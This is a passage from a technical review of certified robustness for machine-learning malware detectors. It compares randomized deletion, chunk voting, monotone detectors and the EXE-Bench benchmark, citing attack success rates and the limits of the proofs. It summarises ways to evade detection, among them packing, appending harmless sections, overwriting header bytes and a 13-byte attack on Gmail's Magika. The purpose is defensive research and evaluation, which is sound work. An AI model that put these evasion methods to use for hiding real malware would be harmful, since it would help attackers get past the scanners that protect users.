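At a 99.5% deletion rate, the median certificate covers both header attacks. The code-moving attack changes more than 120 times as many bytes as that certificate allows, and GAMMA adds about eight times as many bytes as a typical Sleipnir2 program contains.

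Chunk voting can certify single blocks larger than some of these changes, but an attack that fills unused space spreads its bytes over several gaps. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues extend the bound to several blocks by adding up the number of chunks each block can touch.

Suppose an attacker overwrites 35,000 bytes of a program that has 490 chunks of 512 bytes. If the bytes lie in five gaps of 7,000 bytes, they touch at most 75 chunks, and a lead of 150 votes keeps the verdict safe. If they lie in 100 gaps of 350 bytes, they can touch 200 chunks, and the required lead rises to 400.

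### Attacks on RS-Del

Huang and colleagues also tested how often these attacks fool RS-Del, using a model with 97% deletion, whose certified radius cannot exceed 22 bytes. They write that both header attacks tend to fall within their certificates. This is true at 99% or 99.5% deletion, but the 58-byte attack exceeds the certified radius of the model they attacked.

The attacks targeted 500 programs from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. Each attack had up to 200 rounds of search and five attempts per program, and it counted as successful if any attempt succeeded. To keep the computation manageable, RS-Del voted over 100 copies instead of 1,000.

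Two of the attacks use the detector's gradients. A majority vote has no gradients, so Huang and colleagues gave these attacks a substitute that averages the base classifier's scores. The other attacks use only the detector's output scores. Huang and colleagues separately tested RS-Del on programs altered to fool plain MalConv, and the table labels these results "transferred". All figures are success rates in per cent.

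| What the attack changes | Sleipnir2: plain MalConv | RS-Del, direct | RS-Del, transferred | VTFeed: plain MalConv | RS-Del, direct | RS-Del, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves code, using gradients | 73.8 | 56.7 | 0.4 | 94.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Fills unused space, using gradients | 57.9 | 85.3 | 2.9 | 96.0 | 43.9 | 1.0 |
| Moves code, using scores | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
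| Header fields, using scores | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DOS header, using scores | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adds harmless sections (GAMMA), using scores | 99.2 | 54.1 | 99.6 | 76.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

RS-Del helps most clearly against the attack that moves code, for which Huang and colleagues knew of no other defence. It lowers the attack's success rate by 17 to 20 percentage points when the attack is run directly against the model, but the attack still evades RS-Del on more than half of the programs.

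The header attacks say little about smoothing, because they almost never fool plain MalConv either.

Smoothing gave no real protection against GAMMA on Sleipnir2. The attack's success rate was 99.2% against plain MalConv and 54.1% when it searched against RS-Del directly. The lower rate reflects how badly that search worked, because programs optimized against MalConv and then transferred to RS-Del fooled it 99.6% of the time.

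Random deletion leaves the proportion of added content roughly unchanged in every copy. If an attacker adds 2.1 MB from harmless programs to the end of a 250,000-byte program, the added bytes make up nearly nine tenths of both the two megabytes that the detector reads and each copy. Deletion more easily disrupts bytes tuned to MalConv's filters, which probably explains why the gradient attacks transfer so poorly.

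Filling unused space worked better against RS-Del than against plain MalConv on Sleipnir2, but much worse on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suggest that this attack and GAMMA change so much that they drown out the signs of malware. That could explain why the attacks succeed, but not why smoothing helps on VTFeed and hurts on Sleipnir2. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the particular trained model.

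### Attacks on DRSM

Saha and colleagues tried nine attacks on their chunk-voting detector, each on 200 malicious programs that the detector had recognised before the attack. The attack budgets were fairly small: 10 KB for appended bytes, 10 KB for bytes in unused gaps, and 1% of the file for the attack that moves code. Attacks that needed gradients used those of the base classifier.

Success rates are in per cent. The attacker knows the model in every row except the last, where the attacker sees only the model's verdicts.

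| What the attack changes | Plain MalConv | 4 windows | 8 windows | 12 windows | 24 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appends bytes | 82.5 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fills unused gaps | 79.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lengthens the DOS header | 98.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Changes fields in the PE header | 26.5 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changes part of the DOS header | 16.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
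| Changes nearly all of the DOS header | 49.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Moves code | 89.5 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Rewrites instructions in place | 18.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Adds harmless sections (GAMMA) | 24.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An attacker who knows the model can fool plain MalConv on some programs by changing header bytes. Changing part of the DOS header fools it on 16.5% of programs. Certificates of about 100 bytes are therefore useful against a working attack.

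With only four windows, changing the DOS header is still effective even though the header lies in a single window, probably because many short programs have only one vote.

Attacks that move or rewrite code scatter their changes over the file. DRSM's certificate does not cover scattered changes, but these attacks also became less successful. Saha and colleagues suggest that this is because the changes are divided among many windows and so affect each vote less.

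The 24-window version resisted every attack on all but two of the 200 programs. Part of this resistance may come from a tendency to flag files as malicious. Ties count as malware, and clean accuracy is only 90.2%, so the detector would flag nearly one in five harmless programs if all its errors were false alarms. The accuracy figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed malware, so it can't show whether the detector has this tendency.

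GAMMA fooled plain MalConv on 24% of programs in Saha and colleagues' tests, compared with 99.2% and 76.2% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Saha and colleagues ran the attack for 20 rounds with access only to the model's verdicts, while Huang and colleagues allowed 200 rounds and access to its scores. The programs and trained models also differed, so the two papers' success rates are not comparable, even for attacks with the same name.

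### A comparison of smoothing defences

Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues attacked masking, deletion and chunk voting on the same 500 malicious programs from BODMAS. A genetic algorithm with ten candidates and at most 50 steps chose the added content. The table gives detection rates with MalConv as the base classifier. For chunk voting, the number in brackets is the share of programs certified against a change of the attack's size.

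| Attack | Plain MalConv | 20% of bytes masked | 3% of bytes deleted | Chunk voting, 512-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 bytes appended or placed in gaps | 85.0% | 90.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% (95.4%) |
| 4,096 bytes inserted after the headers | 35.6% | 49.2% | 77.2% | 96.6% (96.6%) |
| Ten sections from harmless programs (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 24.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% (93.4%) |
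| Gaps between sections widened and filled | 22.2% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% (90.4%) |
| All of these combined | 33.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% (81.6%) |

The comparison is unfair to random deletion. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues deleted 3% of the bytes and attributed this setting to Huang and colleagues, who deleted 97% in their attack trials. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues may have confused the share deleted with the share kept. No certificate is possible at 3% deletion or at 20% masking, so the table compares one certified detector with two uncertified ones. It doesn't show how RS-Del would have performed at its usual settings.

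Chunk voting did not always have the highest detection rate. With MalConvGCT as the base classifier and chunks of 2,048 bytes, it detected 93.0% of programs under GAMMA, while the plain network detected 93.8% and the masked version 97.0%. Smaller chunks raised chunk voting's detection rate to 94.6%.

The search also missed better attacks. Plain MalConv detected more programs under the combined attack than under GAMMA or widened gaps alone, even though an attacker who can combine changes can also use only the most effective one. The detection rates therefore overstate detection against an attacker with more time. The certified figures do not depend on the search, but those for inserted content rely on the insertion proof, which has omissions such as failing to account for header changes.

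GAMMA must have added much less content in this test than in Huang and colleagues' test. No chunk-voting certificate covers an insertion as long as the file, so for at least 93.4% of the programs, the added content was shorter than the program itself. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues confirm that detection drops sharply once the added content is as long as the original program.

### Why realistic changes escape

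The next table compares RS-Del at 99.5% deletion with chunk voting on 512-byte chunks aligned with the sections. It assumes a very one-sided vote and, for chunk voting, unchanged section boundaries.

| Change | RS-Del | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen header bytes overwritten | covered | covered |
| One byte inserted inside a section | covered | not covered, because later bytes shift |
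| A 20 KB block appended to a 250,000-byte program | too many bytes | covered |
| 35,000 bytes spread over 100 gaps | too many bytes | covered only if the vote is nearly unanimous |
| More harmless content than the program itself contains | too many bytes | too many new votes |
| Code moved or rewritten throughout the program | too many bytes | usually too many chunks |
| The whole program packed | nearly every byte changes | nearly every chunk changes |

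In 2020, Aghakhani and colleagues studied how packing affects static detectors. Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small piece of code that restores it in memory when it runs. The program behaves as before, but its file has almost nothing in common with the original, so the edit distance is close to the length of the file. No certificate that requires most bytes or most chunks to stay the same can cover packing. A detector can't simply flag every packed program, because legitimate software uses packing too.

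Rewriting code in place usually leaves the file's length unchanged. The attack that Saha and colleagues tested replaces instructions with equivalent ones, uses different registers, and reorders instructions where the order does not matter. These edits can occur anywhere in the program's code. RS-Del's instruction-level certificate would cover more of them, but 138 edits are few for a program with many thousands of instructions.

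Some defences try to undo such changes by converting every program to a standard form before classifying it. Huang and colleagues note that this cannot fully reverse the moved-code attack, because recognising code inserted only as a disguise is NP-hard.

### Whether edits measure an attacker's cost

Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance is a reasonable proxy for the effort an attack takes. Many attacks work in small steps, each changing one part of the file while keeping the program working. The distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so an attacker who wants to save time has a reason to keep it small. The researchers acknowledge that some attacks make millions of edits, and describe a limit on edit distance as a step towards more realistic limits.

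Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues object that a radius of 128 bytes is too small, because current attacks usually change thousands. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, reject the size of a change as a measure altogether. An altered image has to look normal to a person, which limits how much an attacker can change. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so heavily changed malware is almost as useful to an attacker as long as it still works.

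Huang and colleagues' measurements support this objection. All five attacks had the same limit of 200 rounds, yet their median changes ranged from 17 bytes to 2.1 MB. Distance therefore does not track effort across attacks, though it may within a single attack. GAMMA made by far the largest changes and needed only the detector's scores, while moving code rarely worked without knowledge of the model.

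Levenshtein distance also counts some simple operations as many edits. For example, an attacker who moves a 1,000-byte piece of code to a new section and overwrites the old location can raise the distance by about 2,000.

A more realistic measure would weight each change by how hard it is for the attacker to make. Gimenez and colleagues note that standard tools can add sections automatically, whereas removing an imported function requires the source code. Criminals who rent malware from its developers may not have that code. Under such a measure, a megabyte of added content could count for less than the removal of one function name.

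### Detectors that added content cannot fool

If attackers can add content with almost no effort, a useful certificate should cover additions of any size. A monotone detector provides this guarantee because adding a feature to a program can raise its malware score but never lower it.

For example, a detector might flag every program that has feature C or both features A and B. A flagged program then stays flagged no matter what features an attacker adds. A rule such as "A and B, unless D is present" is not monotone, because adding D to a flagged program can remove the flag.

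Gimenez and colleagues state the general proof. Let φ(*P*) be the list of features that the detector extracts from a program *P*, let *f* be the score it computes from them, and let *P*′ be any program that the attacker can make from *P*. Two conditions are enough:

1. The allowed changes never lower a feature, so φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P*′).
2. The score never falls when features rise.

Together they give *f*(φ(*P*)) ≤ *f*(φ(*P*′)), so a program scoring above the alarm threshold stays above it. The proof does not depend on the size of the change. As with erase-and-check, the guarantee covers only malicious verdicts, and anyone can add content to a harmless program until the detector flags it.

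Some features don't meet the first condition. For example, an attacker can halve the share of zeros in a file by doubling the file's length with nonzero bytes. The number of sections meets the condition if the attacker can only add sections. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, including the number of imported functions and signs that someone has altered the DOS stub or removed a digital signature.

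They also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one with suitably processed features. The processed feature can be the robust detector's own score, so the theorem gives no method for finding a good detector.

Monotonicity usually reduces accuracy, because no feature can count as evidence that a program is harmless. According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), Incer and colleagues built a monotone malware detector in 2018 and lost about 13% in detection rate, which they considered the trade-off for security.

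### Why non-negative MalConv is not monotone

One way to build a monotone network is to forbid negative weights. If every layer multiplies its inputs by non-negative weights, adds them up and applies a function that never decreases, raising an input cannot lower the output. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, notes that for binary features this amounts to learning a monotone Boolean function, like the rule with A, B and C. He then relaxes the restriction to try to recover accuracy.

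Fleshman and colleagues applied the idea to MalConv in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They wanted to stop attackers from hiding malware behind large amounts of unused content that looks harmless. Saha and colleagues trained a version for comparison with DRSM. Its clean accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 98.6% for plain MalConv. The attacks had these success rates:

| What the attack changes | Plain MalConv | Non-negative MalConv |
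|---|---|---|
| Appends bytes | 82.5% | 23.5% |
| Lengthens the DOS header | 98.0% | 26.5% |
| Adds harmless sections (GAMMA) | 24.0% | 45.5% |
| Changes fields in the PE header | 26.5% | 58.5% |
| Changes part of the DOS header | 16.5% | 58.5% |

A detector can be monotone and still be evaded by changes to header bytes, because overwriting a byte removes the old value as well as adding a new one. But appending bytes or adding sections should never have worked against a monotone detector.

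*Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the problem to the embedding layer, which maps each byte to a vector of learned numbers. An appended byte replaces a padding symbol rather than adding a feature, so some of these numbers may rise and others fall. The filter responses can then fall too, even if the embedding layer has no negative weights. Inserting a section can also shift later bytes into different windows.

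The output layer can also undo the guarantee if the network computes separate scores for "malicious" and "harmless". The verdict depends on the difference between the two scores, and both can rise as content is added. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues report that one released version of non-negative MalConv had such an output layer. They left the method out of their tests because they could not reproduce the original results.

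*Mal2GCN* uses a graph network followed by a classifier. In its experiments, the model was fully robust to added harmless code only when both parts had non-negative weights.

### Monotone detectors with better accuracy

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a detector for Android apps, to try to avoid the loss of accuracy. It represents an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A text model converts each string into a list of numbers, so the detector can process strings that did not occur in the training year, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period.

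Earlier neural detectors effectively add up the lists of numbers that represent an app's features, which lets harmless features cancel out malicious ones. MalSets instead keeps the largest value at each position across the lists. If a malicious feature has the values (0.9, 0.1) and an attacker adds a harmless one with (0.0, 0.6), the combined list changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.6), so no value falls.

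MalSets also requires the last part of the network to be monotone, because otherwise the final score could still fall. For example, if the score were twice the first number minus three times the second, it would fall from 1.5 to 0. If it were twice the first number plus the second, which is monotone, it would rise from 1.9 to 2.4.

The part that converts individual strings has no such restriction and can be as complex as any other network. Herzog and colleagues give this as the reason MalSets is more accurate than earlier monotone detectors. They tested it on 224,965 Google Play apps, with a test period of 30 months. None of five families of attacks evaded it, and under attack it had the highest F1 score of the detectors they compared.

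The guarantee covers additions of any size, but only if every feature of the original app is still present after the attack. Removing even one important feature may be enough to evade detection. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation, although they consider both feasible. Packing a Windows program would break the same assumption, since it can hide imported functions and text from a static detector.

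Gimenez and colleagues propose a partial remedy for substitutions. If an attacker replaces the Windows function CreateFile with its equivalent CreateFileEx, one count falls by one and the other rises by one, so a feature that adds the two counts stays the same. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotone classifier. They can prove it robust only if the attacks can change the features in a finite number of ways, all known during training. Otherwise, they describe it as empirically robust.

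### What a radius in feature space proves

Other certificates limit how far an attacker can move the extracted features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, by Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, represents each Windows program as 2,381 numbers from the EMBER feature extractor, including byte frequencies, text strings, headers and imported libraries. For each copy in the vote, the method zeroes about 20% of the features, in groups of about 50, and adds random noise to 10% of the rest.

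The certified radius comes from Cohen and colleagues' formula for images,

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the lower bound on the winning vote share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the worked example, σ is 0.3 and 90 of 100 copies get the label "malicious". The lower bound is then about 0.78 and the radius about 0.23. The claim is that no change of the feature list by less than 0.23 in Euclidean distance can alter the verdict.

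Cohen and colleagues' proof requires noise on every feature. Here, about 72% of copies (80% × 90%) keep a given feature without noise. Suppose the attacker changes one feature from 5 to 5.01, and the base classifier labels a copy "harmless" if that feature is exactly 5.01 and "malicious" otherwise. It then labels all copies of the original program "malicious", but about 72% of the copies of the altered program "harmless". The same construction works for any change, however small, so the vote alone cannot certify any positive radius.

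Even if the proof were correct, a radius in feature space would not limit how many bytes an attacker can change or what kind of change they can make, unless a second proof bounds how far each allowed file change can move the features. The extractor records some features as counts, so adding one item raises a count by one, which is more than four times the radius in the example. Changing a single byte in a four-byte header field can change the recorded number by millions, but rearranging thousands of bytes leaves the byte frequencies unchanged.

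The attack trial is also weak evidence. Giri and colleagues used a tool that rewrites a program's code while preserving its behavior. Their unprotected classifier still detected 99.80% of the rewritten malware, and the smoothed one 99.86%. A clear difference appeared only after the researchers added random noise to the features, and that noise did not come from an attacker editing a file.

Certificates for PDF malware can come closer to actual file changes because a PDF organises its contents as a tree. Chen and colleagues (2020) certified classifiers against an attacker who inserts or deletes whole branches, so one edit can add or remove any number of bytes. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method encloses all the outputs that such changes could produce, as the certificate for synonym lists does for words. A later PDF detector, CertRob (2024), uses randomized smoothing that respects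 constraints on the features. Giri and colleagues report that CertRob addresses changes to the files as well as to the features.

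## EXE-Bench: thirty malware detectors under one test

Attack results from different studies are hard to compare because the programs, the trained models and the attacker's search all differ. EXE-Bench, a benchmark that Ponte and colleagues published in July 2026, removes most of these differences by training 30 detectors on the same files and scoring them the same way. The files are 749,986 programs from EMBER, dated 2017 or earlier and split at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

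Of the 30 detectors, 24 use a method that can in principle give certificates. They pair each of four networks with each of six methods: random deletion, random masking and four kinds of chunk voting. The networks are MalConv; AvastStyleConv, the benchmark's version of AvastConv; NGramConv, a small network that looks for short byte sequences; and BBDnn, a deeper network that reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file.

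The other six are the same four networks without voting, a network that treats a program's bytes as a greyscale image, and a set of boosted decision trees. Boosting trains many small trees in sequence, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. These trees use EMBER's hand-designed features, such as header fields, imported functions and byte frequencies.

### How the scores work

Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1, and their average determines its overall rank. Accuracy is the F1 score on the test files. Stability is the F1 score on programs from 2019 to 2022, with more weight on periods that have more files. Speed is *e*⁻ᵗ, where *t* is the average time in seconds to classify one program on an ordinary processor.

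For robustness, Ponte and colleagues measure the size of each change by Levenshtein distance. Let DR(ε) be the share of attacked programs that the detector still flags when the change is ε bytes, and ε_max the largest change in the whole benchmark. The score is

*R* = (1/ε_max) ∫ DR(ε) dε, taken from 0 to ε_max.

*R* is therefore the average detection rate over all sizes of change. (The printed formula for DR divides by the number of all attacked programs, whatever the size of the change. That would keep even a perfect detector below 1, which contradicts the description, so it is presumably a slip.)

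The attacks start from 5,000 unpacked programs in the EMBER test set. A genetic algorithm chooses the content, with up to 500 queries to the detector per program. There are three kinds of change:

- overwriting the DOS header, except for the two items that Windows needs
- inserting up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section
- adding 5 to 50 sections of data from harmless programs (GAMMA), with no penalty for size

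GAMMA's changes can reach megabytes in size, and they dominate the robustness score. If the largest change is five million bytes, a detector that caught every program with up to 137 changed bytes (RS-Del's median radius on Sleipnir2) and missed all the others would score 0.00003. Even a certificate for an inserted block as long as a 250,000-byte program would cover only 5% of the range of change sizes.

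### Voting helped some networks and hurt others

The boosted trees have the highest robustness score, 0.80. These are the scores for the four networks:

| Defence | BBDnn | MalConv | AvastStyleConv | NGramConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Random deletion | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Random masking | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Chunks of fixed size | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
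| Fixed number of chunks | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Proportional chunks, in order | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Proportional chunks, random places | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Every defence lowered the scores of BBDnn and MalConv and raised those of AvastStyleConv. Every defence except masking also raised NGramConv's scores. The choice of network affected scores far more than the choice of defence, since BBDnn's worst version scored more than twice as high as the best version of any other network.

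AvastStyleConv's gains are less impressive than they look because the plain network was already poor, with an F1 score of 0.78 on unattacked files. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Ponte and colleagues set for ordinary detectors, that score implies the network missed more than a third of unaltered malware.

The certifiable versions used a plain majority vote, with no limit on false alarms. AvastStyleConv with fixed-size chunks had an F1 score of 0.95, which is consistent with flagging up to about 12% of harmless programs. Some of its extra detections under attack may therefore come from flagging more files in general.

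The robustness score doesn't show this because it counts only malicious programs. A detector that flagged every file would get a perfect robustness score of 1 and, since 53% of the files are malicious, an accuracy score of 0.70. BBDnn with masking has a lower accuracy score, 0.67, so its robustness score of 0.62 is weak evidence that masking resists attacks.

Voting greatly improved stability over time only for AvastStyleConv, whose score rose from 0.03 to between 0.40 and 0.57. MalConv scored 0.52 alone and 0.45 to 0.56 with voting. Voting lowered the scores of the other two networks, from 0.67 to at most 0.66 for BBDnn and from 0.70 to at most 0.63 for NGramConv. Ponte and colleagues note that chunk voting does comparatively well here, and suggest that it gives more weight to the headers, which change less over the years than code does. That explanation seems inconsistent with how the vote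 works, because headers usually fit in one chunk and each chunk has only one vote.

### Why voting might hurt BBDnn

Ponte and colleagues offer two explanations for BBDnn's results. First, voting methods classify small pieces of a file, so content that GAMMA copies from harmless programs can fill whole pieces, which then count as votes for "harmless". Second, plain BBDnn reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so much of what GAMMA adds falls outside that range, and adding more doesn't help the attacker.

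Both explanations are plausible for chunk voting, but nobody has tested them. One test would be to record the votes of original and added chunks separately. If the first explanation is right, the original chunks should keep voting "malicious" until the added ones outnumber them. Adding random bytes instead of harmless content would show whether the origin of the bytes matters or only their number.

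One could test the second explanation by retraining MalConv to read only the first 100 KB and seeing whether its score rises from 0.18 towards 0.79. The amount read can't be the only factor, because AvastStyleConv and NGramConv read about 500 KB, a quarter of what MalConv reads, and both score lower than MalConv.

If the 100 KB limit explains BBDnn's score, the score depends on where attackers add their bytes. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that a short input window may cut off the added bytes and so favour a detector. The only attack that inserts bytes near the front of the file adds at most 4,096, which leaves most of BBDnn's window for the original program.

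Both explanations fit random deletion less well. A randomly thinned copy mixes original and added bytes, so no copy consists of harmless content alone. Ponte and colleagues also cut files to each network's input length because the full method didn't fit in their graphics card's memory. If they did this before deleting bytes, BBDnn with deletion received the same 100 KB as plain BBDnn, and the added sections were still beyond its input. The drop from 0.79 to 0.61 would then need another cause, such as the loss of detail in the copies. If they cut the files afterwards, the surviving bytes could come from much further into the file. At 97% deletion, 102,400 surviving bytes span about 3.4 million original ones.

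### Speed

Random smoothing was the slowest method. Converting the speed scores back into seconds gives about 1.7 to 5 seconds per program with 100 copies, compared with 0.14 for the boosted trees and 0.02 for plain MalConv. Chunk voting with fixed-size chunks or a fixed number of chunks took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, and several of these versions were slightly faster than plain MalConv. Proportional chunks took longer, about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

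Random deletion's rank depends largely on these times. BBDnn with deletion is 22nd overall, but Ponte and colleagues calculate that it would be fourth if speed did not count. A user who scans only a few suspicious files a day might reasonably prefer the ranking that ignores speed.

Certification needs about 4,000 copies per file instead of 100, which would take one to three minutes at the same speed. Ponte and colleagues write that certifiable models would have ranked even lower without their simplifications. Slower speed alone would have little effect on the overall score. The smoothed detectors' speed scores are already between 0.01 and 0.19, so reducing them to zero would lower the average of the four scores by at most 0.05.

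### Attacks and certificates that the benchmark leaves out

Attacking the certifiable detectors directly would have taken too much computation, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only on programs altered to fool other models. They tested the ordinary detectors on these programs too, but also attacked them directly. This difference should favour the certifiable versions, so BBDnn's losses are more convincing and AvastStyleConv's gains are less so. The advantage may be small for GAMMA, because in Huang and colleagues' trials its transferred programs fooled RS-Del at least as often as those from a direct search.

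EXE-Bench also gives no certified radius for any file and no certified accuracy. It omits the deletion and masking rates, which set the highest possible radius. Training was roughly 7 to 18 times faster with deletion than for the plain networks, which suggests that the copies were short and the deletion rate high. There is no such clue to the masking rate. Gibert, one of the benchmark's two lead authors, used 20% masking in earlier work, and no certificate is possible at that rate.

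The results therefore do not contradict the proofs. A contradiction would require a program whose verdict changed after an attack within its certified radius. EXE-Bench includes no certified radii, and nearly all of its score comes from changes that no such certificate could cover. The benchmark does show that a method proven robust to small changes can do worse than the unprotected network against large ones.

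Testing the certificates directly seems feasible. Huang and colleagues needed 17 seconds per program on Sleipnir2. At that rate, certifying all 5,000 attack programs would take one graphics processor about a day per network. Plotting detection separately for changes of up to a few hundred bytes would then show how much robustness the certificates miss.

The benchmark includes no certified version of the winning boosted trees. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* smooths boosted trees that use EMBER features, but its proof does not hold.

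### Certificates in deployed products

No antivirus vendor appears to have reported shipping a detector certified against a bounded number of edits. This is weak evidence that none does, because vendors keep their detectors secret. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) had to infer from public descriptions that these products usually check signatures first, then run a model on the file, then analyse the program's behaviour as it runs. Signatures take hundredths of a second, the file model fractions of a second and the behavioural analysis often several seconds. Random smoothing would make the file model about as slow as the behavioural analysis. In their own reconstruction of such a system, the researchers chose boosted trees as the file model.

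A certificate for one stage protects the whole product only if an attacker can't bypass that stage and no other stage can overrule its verdict. Gmail, for example, uses a network called Magika to recognise an attachment's type and send it to the right scanner, so even a perfect certificate for the PDF scanner doesn't help if Magika sends a malicious PDF elsewhere. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, made Magika misclassify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes in each, without breaking the file format. With some further changes to get past simpler checks, they sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own.

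Thirteen bytes is well within the range of existing certificates, so Magika might be better suited to certification than a malware detector. But Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Certifying 13 overwritten bytes by masking would require hiding about 95% of those bytes, leaving about 80 visible, and it is unclear whether a network could still recognise the file type from them.

Google chose a defence that takes less computation but has no proof. It scrambles Magika's input with one round of the AES cipher and a secret key, which adds less than a microsecond per file. A well-resourced attacker without the key needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system could still succeed. They also tried other random seeds, other architectures and training on attacked files, but not certified smoothing.

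The closest thing to a certificate in a known product is a monotone detector, whose guarantee holds however many features an attacker adds. Microsoft reported in 2019 that it had run such models in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018, and that one of them blocked malware that nothing else caught on about 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft based the models on the 2018 detector by Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner, which found 62% of malware in a test over time, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

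Microsoft combines its monotone models with ordinary ones, whose scores can still fall when an attacker adds harmless-looking features. The guarantee therefore covers the product only where a monotone model can block a file by itself.

Some certification researchers advise against relying on certificates in products yet. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), one of whom also worked on RS-Del, write that certification research is still at a low level of technical readiness and warn of "security theater" if users think a guarantee covers more than it does. They add that certificates can help attackers, because someone who can see a file's certified radius knows that smaller changes are useless and can concentrate the search on larger ones. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.
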